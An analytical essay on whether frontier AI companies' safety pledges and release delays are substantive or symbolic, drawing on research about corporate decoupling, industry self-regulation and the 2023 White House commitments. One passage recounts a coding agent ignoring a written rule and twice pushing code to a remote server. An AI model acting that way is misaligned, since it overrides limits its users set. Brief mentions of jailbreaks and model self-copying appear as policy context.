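# Low-cost safety measures and release decisions at frontier AI companies

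## The question and the rival explanations

A handful of companies build frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. They also publish safety policies, sign pledges with governments, report on their own tests and sometimes announce pauses. Critics argue that some of this activity is conspicuous but costs them little, and that it draws scrutiny away from more important decisions about which models to train and release. Some company leaders reply that the measures are sincere and that competition limits how far one company can go alone.

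Two events from the autumn of 2026 show the distinction. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the wording published in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far a model does what its developer intends) during training and deployment, and to empower an internal team to check that monitoring. Each also agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator and to have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. None of these four commitments sets a condition for starting a training run. *Trump's AI "constitution"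 crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Two months later, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed a training run, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first large stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of data. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. Starting the run in November would also have complied with the accord.

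### Four decisions, and what outsiders can see

The decisions at stake concern training, internal deployment, release and access. Training decisions cover whether and when to begin a run, and at what scale. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model in its own work, before or without public release. After release, the company still controls which customers get access to which version, and with which safeguards switched on. Executives make all these decisions under a board. The accord leaves that arrangement in place, and as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no single method of testing.

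Outsiders can observe release and access fairly well, because customers use the product and its developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders see far less of training and internal deployment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical newsletter article, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know the delay had happened. Nobody outside saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins, and Anthropic alone decides when the security and alignment work is ready. Meanwhile, the company released new models on 22 September and 9 November.

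Legal filings and embedded evaluators give outsiders a partial view of what happens inside a company. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, already mentioned a delay of "more than a month". A false statement in such a document carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors with employee-like access. *Safety claims are becoming legal claims (Anthropic and AP)* (Neely, 2026) describes how Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and internal tools to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR may publish its risk assessments without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in categories fixed beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. But Anthropic still decides what falls into those categories, and the value of the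 arrangement depends on what METR eventually publishes.

### Low-cost, symbolic and substantive measures

A low-cost measure takes little time, revenue, computing power or freedom to make decisions from the company that adopts it. A symbolic measure changes how a company appears without changing what it trains, deploys or releases. A substantive measure changes those decisions, or would change them if its conditions were met. Such conditions cause much of the difficulty in telling the two apart. A promise to halt training at some level of danger may be entirely substantive yet have no visible effect for years, because no model has reached that level.

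A safety measure's cost does not determine its effect. Tech Trenches describes its author's use of coding agents (AI systems that write and change software on their own) under a file of written rules. One agent ignored a rule in capital letters and twice pushed code to a remote server. Tech Trenches concludes that an agent can disregard a written rule but not a hook, a small piece of code that blocks an action. Both measures cost little. A filter against misuse on a released model may likewise cost little and still count as substantive, since it changes what the company deploys.

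A safety measure that sets a company back doesn't necessarily reduce risk, either. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay set Anthropic back considerably, but it lowers risk only if the work done in those weeks succeeds.

### From ethics washing to safetywashing

The accusation is older than the current frontier companies' safety policies, and its vocabulary comes from environmental campaigning. Greenwashing means presenting a product or company as better for the environment than it is. The classic case is a hotel asking guests to reuse their towels, which saves the hotel laundry costs.

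*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner 2018) credits the term "ethics washing" to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner criticized governments as much as companies. He argued that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were treating "ethics" as an easy alternative, a new name for industry self-regulation. In one of his examples, a member of the ethics team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, stressed on a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, and blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. Rather than dismiss ethical commitments, Wagner proposed six minimum criteria for a "thick" one, including independent external oversight, transparent reasons for decisions, and a clear statement of what happens when the commitment and the law conflict.

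The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made the charge of intent more explicit. He had sat on the 52-member expert group that wrote the European Commission's AI ethics guidelines. In an April 2019 op-ed, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best text in the world on the subject. He wrote that the ethics debates served as "elegant public decorations for a large-scale investment strategy". That month he told university leaders that companies "organise and cultivate ethical debates in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019). Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warned against dismissing ethics itself because companies misuse the word.

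Meanwhile, companies were writing more about safety. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted terms in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles contained any form of the word "ethics". Mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose from 64 in 2022 to 687 in 2024, when "ethics" appeared seven times. Word counts cannot show whether the safety work was real, but they help explain why critics needed a new term.

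That term, "safetywashing", came from people who regard powerful AI as very dangerous and think companies do too little about it. *Beware safety-washing*, a forum essay of January 2023, defined it as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company, when this is not the case. The author acknowledged that a very similar post had already appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with AI safety researchers. One of the essay's examples is a company that starts a safety team and features it in the media but gives it little power. The author conceded that some such steps may be better than nothing, but worried chiefly that they could create a false sense of security and weaken the incentive to reduce harm once the appearance of safety has earned public approval.

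Ten months later Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, accused much of that same community of safety washing. In *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (AlgoSoc, 2023), he argued that the government summit at Bletchley Park had legitimised a focus on hypothetical future dangers that drew attention away from documented harms. He thought that testing the model alone gave only a "safety veneer", because harm arises from how people and other systems use it. Critics who use the term therefore disagree about what a company should do. A report full of tests for catastrophic capabilities could count as progress by the earlier essay's standard and as part of the washing by Dobbe's.

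*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, technical sense, for safety benchmarks whose scores track general capability. Developers can use such benchmarks to present ordinary progress as progress on safety. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit where several of these researchers worked, made a much broader accusation on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. It said in a statement, described in Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, that Anthropic was using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while quietly retreating from earlier commitments. Signatories included the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow and a co-founder of xAI, a competitor. They disagreed about whether AI development should slow down or speed up.

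### Five explanations for the same measure

These accusations mostly assume strategic deflection. For that explanation to be true, executives must have expected unwelcome scrutiny, chosen the measure because they believed it would lead lawmakers or journalists to scrutinise them less, and intended to leave training and release unchanged. The accord's text is consistent with this explanation but does not establish it. According to The Western Journal, the signatories accepted that further advances in AI might make it sensible to turn the four layers into binding law. A sceptic could read that as a way to delay legislation, while a supporter could read it as an invitation to legislate.

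Amodei's own explanation is that Anthropic's intentions are sincere but competition constrains it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts responsible practices and rivals copy them to keep up in the market for staff and customers. He writes that this strategy works better for a company in the lead, but that staying in the lead also accelerates the whole field. He admits to "many mistakes" and says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead. This explanation requires that executives want to do more than they do and that rivals' behaviour stops them. If so, they should welcome rules that bind every company, including their own. Amodei does propose legislation in the essay, with mandatory audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, but the Center for AI Safety alleges that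 Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York.

Both accounts treat the company as if it had a single purpose, but no large company does. A visible measure may instead be a compromise between staff who want stronger limits and colleagues who want to ship. Such staff do disagree, and Amodei left OpenAI after disputes over its direction and its approach to safety. The bargaining explanation requires a safety faction strong enough to win a concession but too weak to control the release date. Competition for recruits is a plausible source of that strength. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, scarce researchers can get even executives who care little about a safety measure to adopt it. The featured but powerless safety team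 in *Beware safety-washing* could result from such a compromise, without anyone intending to deceive.

A less dramatic explanation is trial and error. Nobody has long experience of making systems like these safe, and a company may adopt a modest measure because it does not yet know what would work. Amodei calls one of Anthropic's new rules an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. For this explanation to hold, the company must have been uncertain at the start, someone must record the results, and the company must revise the rule to fit the evidence, even when the evidence favours a stricter one. Loosening a rule is only weak evidence of learning. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development unilaterally if safety measures fell short, which could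 reflect either learning or retreat.

Deflection depends on reassuring an audience, whereas marketing the model's power depends on customers or investors hearing a warning about danger and inferring that the product must be powerful. The company must also be counting on that inference. Tech Trenches interprets the training delay as marketing, noting that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the news appeared. This evidence is weak, as Tech Trenches partly concedes, because the index provider MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy. Anthropic had also listed the delay among the risks in its October filing, an unlikely place to advertise. Uljan Sharka, who runs the European AI company Domyn, called the big laboratories' safety talk "a big lie" in an interview with VandeHei (2026), published as *Europe's $2B AI upstart says OpenAI,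 Anthropic are lying about safety*. He competes with those laboratories, so his claims call for as much caution as theirs.

These explanations can be true together. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held" (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). He added that the companies are commercially vulnerable to cheaper rivals, which gives them a reason to favour rules that happen to protect their position.

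### Why conduct is the better guide

Knowing a company's motive would settle the question, but no one can observe it. The relevant conversations are private and usually involve several people with different aims. Executives may also misjudge their own reasons, since it is easy to believe what suits the company. A public declaration of sincerity helps little, because an insincere company can make the same one just as easily. Leaked memos and court documents sometimes show what an executive wrote at the time, but they are rare and usually incomplete.

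Conduct is easier to check than intent, and the law already works partly on this basis. Neely notes that when eight American states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over ChatGPT's safety, they claimed that the company's statements had misled consumers. The allegations remain untested, but a court can compare a statement with a product without deciding what anyone intended. Outsiders can similarly assess a safety measure by checking whether it changed a planned run or release, whether anyone outside the company could confirm the change, and whether the company kept its rule once doing so became expensive. Researchers who study organisations call a gap between policy and practice decoupling, and economists call an act a costly signal if it would be too expensive for an uncommitted company to copy.

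## What other industries show about symbolic and substantive concessions

Political scientists and sociologists have studied the gap between organisations' policies and their practices for decades. Much of their evidence comes from American organisations under pressure from shareholders, environmental campaigners or civil rights law. In several cases, researchers could measure what a company did after it announced a policy, which is much harder with an AI company.

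### Symbolic reassurance in politics

In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), the political scientist Murray Edelman examined why large groups of people stay quiet when laws regulating business do little for them. He wrote about "quiescence" rather than "apathy" because apathy is a state of mind that nobody can observe. A group may be quiet because it doesn't care, sees no hope of change, or has got what it wanted. Edelman concentrated on the last case, and distinguished an interest in resources (goods, or freedom to act) from an interest in symbols suggesting that someone has suppressed a threat.

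Edelman developed the argument in his book *The Symbolic Uses of Politics* (1964). The economist Arnold Kling quotes its second chapter at length in Econlib's *A Must Read* (2010). In Edelman's account, small, organised groups with precise information obtain resources, while large, unorganised groups with vague and stereotyped information obtain reassurance. He also thought that this reassurance helped the organised groups take more. If voters believe that antitrust law or banking controls have dealt with a danger, he argued, companies can claim more than they could without the law. One of his examples was the Federal Communications Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, which he said stressed public service most emphatically when it was allowing control of broadcasting in an area to become more concentrated.

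Kling applied the theory to the new American agency for consumer finance, expecting Elizabeth Warren's role there to reassure the public while banks kept their gains. A reader objected in the comments that financial companies would have no reason to fight Warren if the agency under her were merely symbolic. Another suggested that the fight might itself be staged. A weakness of the theory is that a determined sceptic can describe any reform, and any resistance to it, as a performance. Settling the argument requires measuring who gained and who lost afterwards.

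### Formal structure as ceremony

In Murray Edelman's account, organised groups profit from the public's calm. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explained how a similar gap can open, without anyone planning it, between an organisation's formal structure (its offices, programmes and written policies) and its daily work. The paper argued that organisations adopt formal structures because the law, the professions and public opinion expect them, as well as to coordinate work efficiently, which was the conventional explanation. An organisation that conforms gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive, whether or not the structure helps it do its job.

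Rules written for a whole society often suit a particular task badly. An organisation that enforced them strictly would disrupt its own work, and one that inspected itself closely would create a record of its failures. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations therefore decouple their formal structure from their work. Managers delegate to professionals, seldom inspect the results, leave goals vague and keep performance data out of sight. Hospitals, they wrote, "treat, not cure, patients" and try to ignore information on cure rates. The arrangement lasts because staff and outsiders assume that everyone is acting in good faith.

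The theory also suggests that decoupling is more likely where output is hard to appraise. Customers and governments can inspect a car and discredit a bad one, but it is much harder to discredit a high school graduate. Meyer and Rowan therefore expected more ceremony in schools, government bureaucracies, and research and development units. An AI company's output is only partly easy to appraise, because customers can judge whether its model writes good code but can't easily judge whether the model is safe.

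Lauren Edelman argued in her 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, that laws governing employment tend to be ambiguous, according to a summary in Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*. The Civil Rights Act prohibited discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin without clearly defining discrimination, so employers had to work out what compliance meant and how to measure it. An employer could offer a new office or a written policy as proof of compliance, even if hiring stayed the same. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) cites an example that Edelman and colleagues found at a small liberal arts college, where the affirmative action officer issued policy statements that met the legal requirements but kept discretion over actual hiring and promotion.

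These are all gaps between policy and practice. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argued that a different gap, between means and ends, had become more common and more consequential. In this case, the organisation does what its policy requires, but the policy does little to achieve its stated purpose. For example, a factory might give every worker the safety training its code requires and still have as many accidents as before. An auditor who checked only whether the factory followed its code would find nothing wrong.

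Bromley and Powell expected organisations in this position to respond with more monitoring and evaluation, because it is unclear whether the means serve the end. Internal structures then become more complex, reform never finishes, and resources often move away from the organisation's core goals. The safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues found to track general capability could produce the same gap between means and end. A developer might run all of them conscientiously and learn little about whether its model was safe.

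### Share buybacks that companies announced but did not carry out

Share buybacks let Westphal and Zajac measure decoupling unusually cleanly. In a buyback plan, a company's board authorises it to repurchase a stated number of its own shares, which returns cash to shareholders. In the late 1980s, large investors were pressing American companies to show that executives served shareholders' interests, and share prices usually rose when a company adopted a plan. But the plans did not specify when the company would buy, so executives could announce a plan, benefit from the higher share price and then buy few shares or none.

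The study covered 412 large and medium-sized American companies from 1985 to 1991. Between September 1986 and December 1990 they adopted 544 buyback plans, compared with 148 in the previous five years. For each year after adoption, Westphal and Zajac divided the number of shares the company bought by the number it could still buy under the plan. A low ratio meant the company had done little of what it announced.

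They then asked whether this figure depended on the chief executive's power over the board. Their index of power combined four facts:

- how long the chief executive had served compared with the directors
- what share of the directors had joined after the chief executive
- whether the chief executive also chaired the board
- how much stock the directors owned, since larger holdings strengthen a board's hand

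A statistical model first estimated which companies would adopt a plan. It then estimated how far the adopters carried it out, correcting for that selection. The model also controlled for cash flow, debt, size and stock returns. Without those controls, a company that had run short of money could look like one that never meant to carry out its plan.

Companies whose chief executives had more power over the board carried out less of their plans. Decoupling, or announcing a policy without following it, was more likely where leaders had done it before or had board connections to companies that had. These findings suggest that some executives learned they could do this, but they don't establish what any particular executive intended when announcing a policy.

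For critics of AI companies, the most relevant question is whether such announcements head off stronger demands. In *Symbolic Management of Stockholders*, Westphal and Zajac (1998) studied this question using long-term incentive plans, which were supposed to tie chief executives' pay to company performance. They had found earlier that companies granted no shares under 54% of these plans. In data on more than 400 corporations over ten years, shareholders reacted favourably to plans even when companies did not use them. Adopting a plan symbolically also deterred other reforms that would have reduced the chief executive's control over the board.

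Professional investors may reward an empty promise because, as Westphal and Zajac pointed out, an investor who doubts a plan may still buy the stock if other investors are likely to be impressed. The reward for announcing a buyback also depended partly on shared ideas about how to run a company. According to Kellogg Insight's *(When and How) Do Markets Learn?* (2008), investors reacted badly to buyback announcements until the mid-1980s and favourably afterwards, as those ideas shifted.

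### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme is a closer parallel to AI companies, because it covered a whole industry that the public regarded as dangerous. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. The industry's trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched the programme in October 1989 and required every member to adopt it. Nash compared environmental codes set by trade associations and observed that associations impose them only in industries that citizens and government see as untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking self-control.

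The programme had ten guiding principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices. But *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) points out that the codes told companies which procedures to have and left them to set their own targets. A company had to reduce its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and it might comply by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress and sent the results to the association with its chief executive's signature, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and at the time of the study the association had never expelled a company for failing to meet the requirements.

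King and Lenox set out two opposing predictions. The programme might work without penalties, because members would shame laggards, adopt new norms and share useful techniques. Alternatively, membership might shield bad performers. Outsiders would find it harder to tell good companies from bad ones, and a polluter could cite its membership after an accident as evidence that it had taken care. Bad performers would then have the most to gain from joining, and less reason to improve once they had joined.

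To test these predictions they used the Toxic Release Inventory, in which American factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Members numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned roughly a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a facility of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit, and scored each facility by the difference:

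relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions

A positive score meant that a facility was dirtier than comparable ones. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's facilities and tracked how that average changed from year to year. They also measured the change in each company's total emissions.

Companies with higher emissions than comparable firms were more likely to be members, as were companies in dirtier parts of the industry. King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. These findings are strong evidence that joining was not in itself a sign of good performance, but weaker evidence that the programme achieved nothing. King and Lenox noted that members might teach their suppliers and customers, and that the programme might raise expectations of companies outside it. If so, non-members would have improved as well, and the comparison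 would not show the benefit. Toxic releases are also a poor measure of how well a company prepares for a rare disaster like Bhopal.

In The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the industry as a whole had been cleaning up over time, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production.

### Early joiners and closely inspected plants

An average for all members can hide large differences between them. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied the Climate Challenge, a voluntary agreement with the US Department of Energy, which ran from 1995 to 2000 and in which electric utilities promised to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. As a group, participants did no better than utilities that stayed out, but early joiners reduced their emissions more than late joiners. Early joiners also faced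 more political pressure in their home states. Late joiners could benefit, with little effort, from the good reputation others had established for the programme.

Westphal and Zajac (1994), in *Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans*, found a similar pattern in executive pay. Early adopters were more likely to use incentive plans to align the interests of executives and shareholders, while later adopters were more likely to want the appearance of control. Companies with powerful chief executives or poor past performance were especially likely to leave their plans unused. The date a company adopts a measure can therefore help show its motives, but only when there are enough earlier and later adopters to compare.

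Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied how regulators could get companies to keep their commitments to regulate themselves. They used data from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to find and report their own violations. These facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record.

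Threats and regular inspection give companies different reasons to act, which may explain why the results differ. A company that volunteers under threat of punishment probably wants the threat to go away, and may lose interest once it has. Regular inspection of a whole industry continues after the company's announcement and applies to rivals too, so a company that follows through is less likely to fall behind one that doesn't. Short and Toffel concluded that self-policing could add to ordinary enforcement but could not replace it, since the facilities with bad records, which a regulator would most want to reform, were the least likely to keep their word.

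### How a voluntary measure can pre-empt a law

A voluntary measure can also affect whether lawmakers act at all. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models this as a game between an industry and the citizens its pollution harms. The industry first decides how much to clean up voluntarily. Citizens see the result and decide whether to spend time and money organising and campaigning for a law. If they do, both sides try to influence the government, which then decides how strict to make the rules.

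To illustrate the game with invented numbers, suppose a law would be worth 100 to citizens and campaigning for it would cost them 60. They would campaign and come out 40 ahead. Now suppose the industry first makes voluntary cuts worth 50 to them. The law would then add only 50, less than the cost of campaigning, so they would not campaign. The industry would have avoided the stricter law by making cuts worth half as much to citizens.

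Citizens are also better off in this example, with 50 instead of 40. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett identified conditions under which voluntary action benefits both sides because neither has to pay for a political fight. Pre-emption doesn't require deception, and the measure that achieves it may be substantive. If campaigning cost only 10, the industry would have to offer cuts worth more than 90 to prevent a law. Companies therefore offer more when political organisation is cheap and effective. In line with this, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found that companies reduced toxic releases when the threat of regulation, measured by conservation group membership, grew.

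Citizens can lose out, however, if they overestimate the voluntary cuts. Suppose they believe the cuts are worth 50 when the true value is 5. They will still not campaign, and will get 5 instead of the 40 they could have won. Critics of symbolic measures have this situation in mind, and it depends on outsiders being unable to measure the result.

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2019), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether people react as the model predicts. In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, even modest voluntary environmental programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

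The response of officials and activists is more striking because they know more about regulation than most voters do. But such an experiment measures what people say they want after learning about a programme, with no rival or campaigner arguing that the programme is worthless. It can't show how many laws companies have avoided this way.

According to Basta, writing in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, some people argue that the chemical industry began Responsible Care as a defensive move to head off "an avalanche of regulation" after Bhopal. Basta thought the programme had since become much more demanding.

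### How talk can become binding

The later history of Responsible Care supports a more hopeful account of symbolic measures, in which a company is gradually bound by what it says. An industry representative told The Duke Chronicle that by 2002 the industry had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. Basta described the later programme as having mandatory compliance and auditing. According to a federal government report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in helping the programme achieve its promise.

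King has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and stricter rules do not prove that pollution fell. Still, the sequence, which took more than a decade, is plausible. Researchers compared the programme's claims with public emissions data, and the industry later accepted outside checks that it had previously done without.

Staff inside a company can entrench a symbolic policy. Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management* follows American employers from 1961 to 1996. In the 1970s, active enforcement of vague antidiscrimination law led employers to hire specialists, who designed equal opportunity programmes. The Reagan administration cut back enforcement in the early 1980s, but by then the programmes were well established and had specialists to defend them, and they outlasted much of the government pressure that had produced them. They may have survived without making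 hiring fairer, and Lauren Edelman's work gives reason to check.

Meyer and Rowan had similarly written that people inside an organisation commit themselves both to supporting its ceremonial front and to "making things work out backstage". Safety researchers whom a company hires partly for appearances may do useful work that its published policy doesn't mention.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk*, Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argued that companies should sometimes announce ideals for corporate social responsibility (CSR) that they don't yet meet. Employees and critics can then hold the company to those ideals, which can push its managers to meet them. If outsiders treat every unmet ideal as hypocrisy, companies may learn to promise only what they already do. The argument is mainly theoretical, and it holds only if someone remembers the statement and the company cares about being embarrassed.

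Haack, Schoeneborn and Wickert (2012), in *Talking the Talk, Moral Entrapment, Creeping Commitment?*, studied the Equator Principles, a voluntary standard for managing the social and environmental risks of large projects that banks finance. Drawing on accounts from people involved, they argued that a bank that adopts the standard for the sake of its reputation can find itself morally bound by its own statements and gradually become more committed. Their evidence shows how this can happen but not how often, and because they studied a standard that lasted, it leaves out promises that were forgotten.

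Early on, an outsider may be unable to tell whether a company will eventually put its policy into practice. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) draws on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies, with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure had different kinds of gaps between policy and practice, for different reasons. Where parts of a company responded without central coordination, the gap could be deliberate or unplanned. The five explanations for AI companies' measures include both possibilities, so finding a gap does not by itself favour deflection over bargaining or trial and error.

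### When measures had substance, and how far the lessons carry over

Outside pressure that continued after the announcement is the factor most consistently associated with substantive concessions in this research. The pressure came from inspectors in the Clean Air Act study and from state politics in the Climate Challenge. For buybacks, it had to come from a board that the chief executive did not dominate. In his essay for the Tuck School of Business, King reported that effective industry programmes rely on campaigning groups or the threat of government regulation to discipline members. These programmes often use third parties to check compliance, and the better ones have a forum for writing new rules as problems appear.

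The American nuclear power industry had a regulator to back up its self-regulation. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that assesses power plants. The institute has twice given its assessment to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which then did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. The institute didn't need the power to close a plant because the regulator had it. An AI evaluator without such a regulator behind it can rely only on publicity.

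Some differences favour the AI companies. King and Lenox's sample of chemical manufacturers had about 1,500 firms, and free riding is a serious problem in large groups. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main challenges to self-regulation. In a small group, one or two members may care enough about the shared benefit to contribute more than their share. A handful of frontier companies can also watch one another more easily than 1,500 chemical firms can. But a small group can also more easily get every member into a voluntary programme, and in the experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, full participation weakened support for regulation the most.

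The small number of frontier AI companies also limits what anyone can learn. Researchers studying hundreds of firms can compare early adopters with late ones, or weak boards with strong ones, while controlling for size and wealth. An apparent pattern among six or seven companies, each with an unusual history, could easily be chance. The older findings also describe averages, so knowing that late joiners usually did less would not tell us whether a particular late joiner was sincere.

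Measurement is a greater obstacle. King and Lenox could study Responsible Care because the government had required factories to report toxic releases since 1987, before the programme began. Share buybacks are even easier to count. There is no comparable figure for the chance that a new model will help someone build a weapon or escape its developer's control, and a company may go years without an accident through luck. Researchers can check whether an AI company ran the tests it promised or delayed a model it said it would delay, but they have much less evidence on whether those steps made anyone safer.

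The studies also followed companies for years. King and Lenox had six years of data after Responsible Care began, and Westphal and Zajac allowed each buyback plan five years. Frontier companies replace their models within months and have already rewritten some of their safety policies, so a company may drop a promise before anyone has had time to test it.

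## Pledges signed with governments, 2023 to 2026

A few of the AI companies' promises are old enough for researchers to check. The oldest large set dates from July 2023, when President Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had made eight voluntary commitments on AI safety. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

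### The eight White House commitments of 2023

According to the government's announcement, reproduced in HS Today's *Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies Make Voluntary Commitments*, the companies promised to:

- test their systems before release, partly with the help of independent experts
- share information about managing risks with one another, governments and researchers
- protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and insiders
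- help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems
- develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-generated content
- publish what their systems can and can't do, and which uses are appropriate
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy
- build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The first promise is the most relevant to release decisions, but it only required companies to run tests. The companies didn't name a result that would stop them from releasing a model.

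The commitments also left out every model already released. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, explain that the July version applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any released at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed the threshold to the signing company's own best model. Under the July wording, a company well behind the leaders could have signed without taking on any duties.

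Companies faced no penalty for breaking the voluntary commitments, and nobody set up a system to monitor compliance. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments remained in place.

Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* looked at the results after one year. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, said most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. The companies had promised bug bounties, which are rewards for people who report flaws, but the wording was so loose that a bounty could exclude many of a model's flaws and still arguably comply. Google, Microsoft and Meta's programmes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model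 to ignore its safeguards.

Microsoft and Meta also did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, although the commitments mention this. Meta replied that it tested for autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be a precursor to self-copying.

### Scoring sixteen companies

Wang and colleagues later made a more systematic assessment. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each with a quotation from the original text. They used only material that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 if this material showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

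The commitment to protect model weights, for example, was scored on three indicators. Anthropic got the first point for describing security measures designed to protect its weights, and the second because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for detecting insider threats.

The third indicator came from a promise to limit access to the weights "to those whose job function requires it". Anthropic's policy discussed tools for managing access but did not specifically say that the company restricted access to the weights, so Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic 0 on this indicator. Anthropic scored two out of three for this commitment (67%) and 24 out of 30 overall (80%).

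Wang and colleagues found that the companies averaged 52% overall. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. The commitment made little sense for some of those companies because they largely do not develop models, but the 11 also included Meta and Nvidia.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, while the eight that signed in September averaged less than 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something before the scoring ended. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's existing practices fitted the commitments better. Early joiners also did better in the Climate Challenge, but with only 16 companies, it is hard to separate the effect of signing early from the effects of size and wealth.

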